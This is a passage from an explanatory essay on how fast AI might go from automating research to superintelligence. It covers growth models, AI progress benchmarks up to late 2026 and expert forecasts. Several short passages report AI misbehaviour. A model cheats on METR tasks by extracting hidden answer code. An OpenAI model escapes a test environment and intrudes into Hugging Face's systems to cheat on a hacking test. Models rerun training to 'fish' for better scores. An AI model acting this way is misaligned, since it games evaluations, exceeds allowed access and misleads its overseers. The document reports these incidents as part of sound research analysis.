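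Better research taste gets more out of each experiment without new chips. But in the median case of the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, AI's taste doesn't improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17% they shrink at least as fast as in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

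The full model also includes better coding and a growing supply of chips, both of which shorten takeoff. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, it gives a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance of doing so within three years. Lifland's own estimates, adjusted for what the model omits, are 30% and 60%. He adjusts them mainly because AI may also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The chance that the interval lasts more than three years is therefore 57% in the model and 40% in Lifland's estimate.

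In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project accounted for the time it takes to train a new model. A better algorithm doesn't improve the AI researchers until a company trains a model that uses it, and including this delay made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. In the same update, Lifland raised his estimates of how quickly research taste improves, which makes takeoff faster. Another forecaster allowed for steps in real research that parallel work cannot shorten, and gave a 25% chance that they would stretch takeoff to at least six months. All these figures assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government that slowed it down would lengthen the interval.

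In the model, settings that make automation powerful tend to produce both an early start and a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast for automated coding, which marks the start, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But he had already questioned whether an early start implies a fast takeoff, because if AI took decades to reach that level, companies would by then have accumulated vast numbers of chips, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

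The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and many of its settings are guesses. A researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, built a model with only eight, described in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It leaves out the full automation of coding and the superhuman research taste that produce the fastest results in the larger model. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most simulations AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035, which is between 10 and 23 doublings. Very large gains therefore don't depend on the more speculative parts of the larger model, although a range of 13 doublings leaves much uncertainty about what such systems could do.

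### Tasks that AI cannot do

The basic equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace one strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

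Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, research can't move faster than people do the remaining tasks. If AI takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, and the supply of AI labour stops growing.

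Tadepalli's ratio for efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. It is based on AI getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year while staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli's ratio for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold. It combines the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete with data on how long research-related tasks take people. Each time the length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

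Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that the ranges only reflect how far the published evidence disagrees, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, which is more informative. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore help settle the question more than any other data.

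### The dispute over computing power

Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips those researchers need for experiments. A laboratory that can run only a hundred experiments at a time, each occupying one researcher, gains nothing by hiring more than a hundred researchers. If AI research is like this, a large increase in the number of AI researchers will soon leave many of them waiting for chips, and the acceleration will stop.

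Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace computing power in research, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully, and the condition for an explosion is still that of the basic equation, a/b greater than 1. When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort, however many AIs do the thinking. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion by themselves.

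They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying far more computing power per researcher, that suggests the two are substitutes. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, high enough for an explosion to be possible.

But the most advanced models were also growing, so an experiment close to their scale needed more computing power every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore reran the analysis, replacing a company's raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could afford. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages. The new estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that labour can hardly replace experiments. More efficient algorithms would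 not help, because they reduce the cost of the experiments and the cost of training frontier models in the same proportion.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used one-third as much computing power for research as for training every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. The categories in the two sources may not match exactly. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a wrong ratio could badly distort the second result in particular.

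AI researchers might also find ways around a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu note that someone who can predict the result of a full-scale experiment from one a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. They assume AIs will be no better at this than people. If AIs are better, the shortage will ease. The AI Futures Project adds that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could shift to research that needs more thought and fewer chips.

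A shortage of chips can cap research effort at a low or a high level. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important. If σ is 0.5, unlimited AI labour can at most double research effort. If σ is 0.9, it can multiply research effort by up to 512. A burst of progress that ended at the higher cap would not count as an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's sense, but it could still leave people much less time than they had expected.

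Cunningham and colleagues discuss another way that a shortage of computing power could slow progress. Algorithms have tended to improve faster for large models than for small ones. If many new ideas help only in larger training runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips will eventually gain little from additional ideas. But researchers may have found so many such ideas because their companies kept buying chips. If the supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips they have.

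### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

The basic equation also assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and ask how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On their rough figures, a/b is about 1 and doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For research effort to keep pace with software efficiency, each point must make research about 15% more productive.

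So far the gain appears to be smaller. After Anthropic's models had gained 16 points, the company's engineers reported that its AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, and even a fourfold increase works out to only 9% per point. They conclude that AI is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but they see signs that the return is rising and do not rule out that it will soon pass the threshold.

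The same paper gives reasons an acceleration might start and then stall. If the code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can improve it by at most a factor of two. Or AI might cut one part of training to almost no time while another part, which it can't improve, takes as long as before. Total training time then stops falling until AI can speed up the second part too. Forecasters who extrapolated from either burst of progress would expect superintelligence much too soon.

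An acceleration could also be narrow. AI may learn to improve algorithms quickly because a computer can check the results, while improving slowly at work where success is harder to measure, such as running a company or negotiating a treaty. Such an AI would keep breaking records on research benchmarks without coming much closer to being godlike. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. But they note that a narrow system might discover a much better way for AI to learn, and its successors could then improve at everything else.

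Revenue from capable AI could weaken the bottlenecks by paying for more chips and data, which help to produce more capable AI. This loop is slower than one that runs through software alone, but it can continue after software progress has stalled. An estimate that holds chips fixed may therefore be right that a software explosion will stall, but still overestimate the interval before superintelligence. The loop also depends on outside conditions, such as whether investors keep investing and whether communities allow new data centres.

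### How many doublings?

None of these models can be used to work out how many doublings separate human-level AI from godlike AI. The figure of ten in the worked example is invented, and no experiment has measured the real number. S describes how much work AI can do with a given set of chips, but whether an AI is godlike also depends on what people and other AIs do to defend themselves. A thousandfold gain in efficiency might let a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers without making any of them better at seizing power.

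The AI Futures Project partly avoids the problem by defining superintelligence in terms of the gap between the best people and the median professional. This gives the model an end point, but the group describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. Superintelligence defined this way may also fall well short of godlike.

How much it matters that we don't know the number of doublings between human-level and godlike AI depends on the exponents. With the slowest settings in the table, five doublings would take just under three years and twenty about 21 years. Someone who puts godlike AI twenty doublings past the human level could reasonably expect decades of warning at that pace. With the fastest settings, five doublings take 19 months and twenty take 25, so an error of fifteen doublings changes the date by only about half a year. That holds only while software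 can keep improving. If it reaches its limit after twelve doublings, the remaining eight have to wait for more chips.

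## What AI progress up to late 2026 shows

Growth models mostly describe a future in which AI does the research, but two forecasts in the timeline argument also apply to existing systems. One is that the first highly capable AIs are far from godlike, and the other is that people and AIs build the next ones together. Events up to late 2026 partly test both.

### How fast AI has improved

A single benchmark is little use for comparing AI systems over many years, because the best systems eventually all score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, therefore combines many benchmarks. For each one, Epoch AI fits a curve that relates a model's place on the index to its expected score. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put them all on one scale, even if an easy benchmark is only useful for comparing models from 2023 and a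 hard one for comparing models from 2026. An index value is abstract by itself, but the curves convert it into expected scores on particular tests.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, beating the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The record therefore rose 13 points in about five months, compared with about six at the rate Epoch AI estimated. A few record-holders are weak evidence of a new trend, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days, so the gain wasn't limited to one company. The close race also fits Hanson's expectation that no single project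 would leap far ahead of the rest.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete with a given reliability. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take an expert two hours. The model may need only ten minutes for such a task, and it may be very bad at other kinds of two-hour work, such as settling a dispute between colleagues.

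In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, though a forecaster warns in the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* against taking that figure literally. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assessed the newest public models. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, those models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The increase from 110 minutes to a 40-hour week is between four and five doublings, which would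 have taken about two and a half years at the older rate but took less than two.

The full title of METR's update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In mid-2026, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection took people 16 hours or more, and METR has often had to estimate how long people would need for the longest ones. Cheating also makes measurement harder. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three estimates of Sol's horizon: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of them robust.

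Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This made some of the early growth easier, but it can't account for the more recent doublings, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with each multiple of human time outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes.

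Even by the highest estimate, Sol would fail about half the time at programming jobs of seven working weeks, which is impressive but far from godlike. A more worrying incident also suggests that AI's powers are limited. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, recounts in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a library of AI models, to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against such behaviour beforehand. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and both companies repaired the flaws, so although the model could do real harm, people could still catch it and respond.

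### Uneven ability

AI has come closest to outdoing the best humans in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations that about 10,000 AI agents produced in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

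In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Epoch AI released three days before that proof appeared, Hong (2026) tested six models on much more ordinary work, using tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two models with the highest scores on its index.

Models also struggle to take a research idea from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better method for the later stages of training a model. It compared the results with SDPO, a technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, which came from a recent paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, or 15% after allowing for the fact that it made training much slower. Even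 this small improvement seems to have come from copying methods it already had access to.

Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also failed to match it, so a shortage of ideas wasn't the only obstacle. But the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

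The likely reason, as with the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, is that a computer can check some results and not others. Developers can let a model attempt millions of proofs and reinforce whatever works, which is much harder to do with research plans or tactful emails. METR found the same divide in its November update, and according to Faisal, it also appears in OpenAI's data.

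This unevenness makes it hard to say what counts as "human level". Kaplan argues that intelligence is a range of competencies that may not be measurable, and that comparing machines with people is "a fool's errand". The ECI is open to this criticism because a single number can hide brilliance at some tasks and incompetence at others. But the definition of superintelligence doesn't depend on a single scale, because one can compare AI with the best people skill by skill.

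The larger difficulty is deciding when the interval in the timeline argument begins. Suppose AI overtakes the best mathematicians in 2026 and, to use two invented dates, the best programmers in 2028 and the best managers in 2034. On a strict definition, AGI arrives only in 2034, when AI has had eight years to improve at mathematics beyond the human level. Only the last few skills would then need to improve much for the system to be superintelligent, so the interval after AGI could be short. Someone who counts from 2026 would see a much longer interval for the same events. A forecast that superintelligence will come "long after" AGI is therefore not very informative unless the forecaster specifies which abilities AI must have for the interval to begin.

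### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky predicted that AI would go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein almost instantly, a prediction Collier held against him. Yudkowsky argued that the gap between the two looks enormous to people but is very small on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, so an AI that reached the village idiot's level would soon pass Einstein's.

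How badly the prediction failed depends on the skill and the starting date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It could chat fluently and write short pieces of code, but it often got simple arithmetic wrong. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis four years later, or a little over six years after GPT-3, the 2020 model from which ChatGPT descended. In mathematics, the crossing took far longer than the days or weeks in the *Superintelligence FAQ*'s fast case and far less than the fifty years in its slow case. In the kind of office work that Hong tested, AI has not finished crossing.

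Yudkowsky has a partial defence. AI research began in the 1950s, so machines took more than sixty years to reach the level of a clumsy chatbot and only about a tenth as long to go from there to proving a famous theorem. The human range was narrow compared with all the progress that AI has made. His argument about feedback also concerned AI that improves itself, whereas people did nearly all the research for most of this period. His prediction was wrong about how long AI would spend in the human range, but that doesn't refute the idea that progress will accelerate once AI does the research.

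For planning safety work, the length in years matters more than the proportion. Four to six years gave researchers time to study many generations of models and find out how they cheat, but it would not be enough for someone who expected a whole career's warning.

### How much AI contributes to AI research

Google DeepMind gave one of the more cautious accounts of AI's role in building its successors. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI had automated some of the work, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company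 attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

In an interview published on 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that AI now helps to design models, generate training data and debug successors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this loop runs without people, and said they would keep overseeing it.

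The two statements may both be true. As the growth models assume, each improvement tends to need more research effort than the last, so AI could supply much of the extra effort without making progress any faster than before. Alternatively, AI's contribution may have grown between the two statements. The interview includes no measurement that would show which explanation is right, and an executive has an obvious interest in describing a series of product launches as a breakthrough.

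In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes how its own work has changed. Until 2023, people wrote the company's code and documents much as they would at any technology firm. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the next stage, when an AI designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, and writes, "We are not there yet". Recursive self-improvement in the broader sense, where AI contributes to the research, is well under way.

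The same article reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Research has not necessarily sped up eightfold. One example, from a LessWrong discussion of an analysis by METR's Kwa, is a team that uses easily produced code to test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Writing code is also only part of the job, and the other parts still take time.

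*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that an outside team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and the team tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. On those figures, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help.

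This is some of the best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it has large gaps. The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore cannot fully check the conclusion.

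Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could suggest a one-off jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when one includes Anthropic's unreleased models. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Newman's long interval depends on the guess that experiments and hardware will hold AI back. METR's finding weakens that guess, though a year is a short time and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

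Experiments can separate AI's contribution from everything else that changes inside a company. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people worked with a randomly assigned AI model for eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those working with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made this joint work 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one small task, of a kind that suits AI.

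In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn set out to measure research taste, a less mechanical skill and the last human advantage to disappear in the AI Futures Project's model. Each AI model designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so none could win by being a better programmer. They also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts.

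That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend held throughout, the best model in December was about a quarter as efficient as the best expert, and AI matched the expert around the middle of 2026. In this one skill, AI would have gone from clearly worse than leading experts to clearly better in less than a year. The result also matters to the dispute over computing power, because it suggests that AI can get more out of the scarce chips available for experiments.

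Eight tasks can't represent all of research judgement, and a similarly named test gave a weaker result. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether a model can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had given their preferences. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5, an earlier model than Opus 5.5, scored 60% at its highest effort, and guessing would give 50%. Choosing the next experiment on a defined problem may be easier to learn than judging which problem deserves attention.

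People still do some essential parts of AI research and development. METR (2026) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### Newport's objection

AI companies expect much more than this. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that industry leaders thought machines were beginning to speed up their own development. A joint statement reproduced by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research".

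The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks such talk hides a lack of technical knowledge. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to create a superintelligence or whether one is possible. If it is possible, he thinks it will require many key innovations, and making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. In his view, the companies avoid the problem by assuming that their models will solve it, which he calls a "warmed-over version" of an idea that futurists have promoted since Good's paper in the 1960s.

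Owen and Bye's experiment supports him. If superintelligence requires several new inventions, AI's ability to invent is what matters, and two leading models with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time could not match one recent paper. The measured speed-ups mostly concern improving existing methods, and making those improvements twice as fast won't necessarily produce a missing idea. No company has published a method that it can show will lead to superintelligence.

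Newport is less convincing when he treats self-improvement as only a rhetorical device. Good had no working system to measure, but researchers now have them, and both METR's assessment and TasteVal found AI contributing to the work of improving AI. Developers have also repeatedly produced abilities without knowing in advance how to build them. In 2022 nobody could have specified how to build a machine that would prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet AI proved it ten weeks after Newport's essay. Training finds many of the details that engineers can't specify. That may or may not continue all the way to superintelligence, but not knowing how to build it is weak evidence that it is distant.

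Kaplan makes a different argument for a limit. A programmer can cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but can never make the page arrive before the user asks for it. He argues that AI will reach a ceiling in the same way. The browser's ceiling is easy to find because loading time can't fall below zero. AI surely has some ceiling too, but nobody knows where it lies for research ability, or whether it is anywhere near the human level.

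Newport still wants governments to intervene, because he thinks the pursuit of superintelligence already makes companies reckless. He gives the Hugging Face intrusion as an example.

### A gradual rise and a changing pace

Up to late 2026, AI has improved gradually, over years rather than decades, and people and AI have built each recent generation together. People's share of the work is shrinking fastest in programming and proof, where computers can check the results. This is good evidence for the forecasts that early AIs would be weak and that people and AI would build their successors together, at least for the systems built so far.

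Gradual progress is weaker evidence for a long interval before superintelligence. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected progress to be gradual while people did most of the research, so several years of it don't show which of them is right. A change of pace as AI takes over the research is more informative. So far, METR has tentatively found one at Anthropic, while Google has reported no significant change.

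## What experts forecast and how well they have done

In most surveys about the future of AI, researchers ask when it will reach human level. The timeline argument depends on how long AI will then take to become superintelligent, and only a few researchers have asked experts about that.

### Forecasts of the interval

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined human-level AI as a system that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and told respondents to assume that such a system would exist one day. Respondents then gave the probability that AI that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within 2 years of that day and within 30 years of it.

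| Group | Replies | Median for 2 years | Median for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 10% | 60% |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 5% | 50% |
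| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 10% | 75% |

These experts thought superintelligence was unlikely to arrive within two years of human-level AI, which supports the second step of the timeline argument. But they thought it would probably arrive within 30 years. Most of the probability falls between those two points, and Müller and Bostrom did not ask respondents to divide it further, so the answers fit an interval of three years as well as one of 29.

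The overall figure of 75% is also high in large part because 42% of the replies came from people at the AGI conferences, who expected the fastest progress. Individual answers to the 30-year question varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. If half the respondents had answered 0% and the other half 100%, it would have been about 50. Some respondents must have been nearly certain of superintelligence within 30 years while others thought it unlikely.

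Müller and Bostrom's interval runs from when AI matches a typical worker to when it is far better than the best one, so it includes the whole range of human skill. The expected wait should be shorter if it is counted from when AI matches top professionals. An older poll they cite, of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference, suggests that enthusiasts thought the range of human skill was narrow. Respondents gave AI an even chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing for human in conversation by 2040, and doing Nobel-level research by 2045.

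AI Impacts put a similar question to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, a much less specialised group than Müller and Bostrom's. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of reaching human level, which matches Müller and Bostrom's overall figure.

Müller and Bostrom concluded that superintelligence was likely within a few decades and might well be bad for humanity, and that this was "reason enough" to study its impact before it was too late.

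### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of predicting world events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the panel's superforecasters qualified by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

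In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a demanding form of AGI. The system would have to be on sale to the public, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance that it would arrive by 2065.

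These figures are conditional on AGI arriving this century, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying the figures by 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The date by which these experts consider AGI more likely than not is therefore somewhat later than 2050, but they also see a one-in-five chance of it within 13 years.

Müller and Bostrom's interval begins when an AI can do most jobs as well as a typical worker. Such an AI would fall well short of the institute's AGI, so part of the interval would already have passed by the panel's date for AGI. Adding the whole interval to that date is therefore not a sound way to estimate when superintelligence will arrive.

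Other groups expect AGI much sooner. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey of people who work in national security by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The respondents' median best guess for AGI's arrival was 2032, and the median respondent was 90% confident that it would exist by 2040. Croxton (2026) reported in November, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that some experts think superintelligence itself may arrive as soon as 2027. At the other extreme, Hanson estimated in 2019 that human-level AI was a century or more away.

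Researchers have also said how fast they want AI to develop. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which about four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it. The two results do not establish that opinion has shifted, because someone can oppose maximum speed without wanting a slowdown. "Slowing" could mean anything from a few weeks' delay to an international treaty. A researcher may also want a slowdown because of fraud or job losses while expecting superintelligence to be far off, so these answers are weak evidence of the length of the interval.

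### How much the wording matters

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took part in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 69 years. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better than people should be able to do every job.

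The forecasts also changed a lot between surveys. The 2023 survey's date for AI outperforming humans at every task was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's, and its date for automating every occupation was 48 years earlier. AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical, though it drew respondents from six conferences and journals instead of two.

Some of the precision in these dates comes from the analysis. Respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. If one person is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain it will arrive in 2130, averaging their dates gives 2080, when neither expects it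 to arrive, while averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance that it arrives in 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute initially misread one of its own 2025 questions, presenting the result as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" from three scenarios as the closest match to events. A panellist could expect 23% of colleagues to choose that scenario and still be almost certain that it would not happen. After critics pointed out the difference, the institute reworded the result in the report and in its *Introducing LEAP*.

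The 2026 question about AGI avoids that mistake, but it still depends on opinion, because panellists forecast the year in which most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Experts may well argue for several years over whether a system qualifies, and the system could be in use long before most of the panel agrees.

### Who answers

People who think the subject is silly may not reply to surveys about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They checked for this problem by pressing 28 non-respondents to answer. Only three did, and they did not expect human-level AI to take unusually long, but three people are too few to show whether the survey missed skeptics.

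Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. AI Impacts had checked for bias in who took part and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that the results were skewed by differences in response between groups such as academics and company staff, but it doesn't rule out that the more worried people within each group were more likely to reply.

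Whom a survey invites can matter even more. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, which many of the field's prominent figures attended, 41% of those who answered thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years. Three years later, the AGI enthusiasts expected AI to do Nobel-level research by 2045. The questions differed, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap.

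O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* because they thought a few powerful people dominated public debate and drew attention to extreme promises and threats. They believe theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers to date. A large sample gives a better picture of what the profession believes, but many researchers can still be wrong in the same way.

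### How the forecasts have turned out

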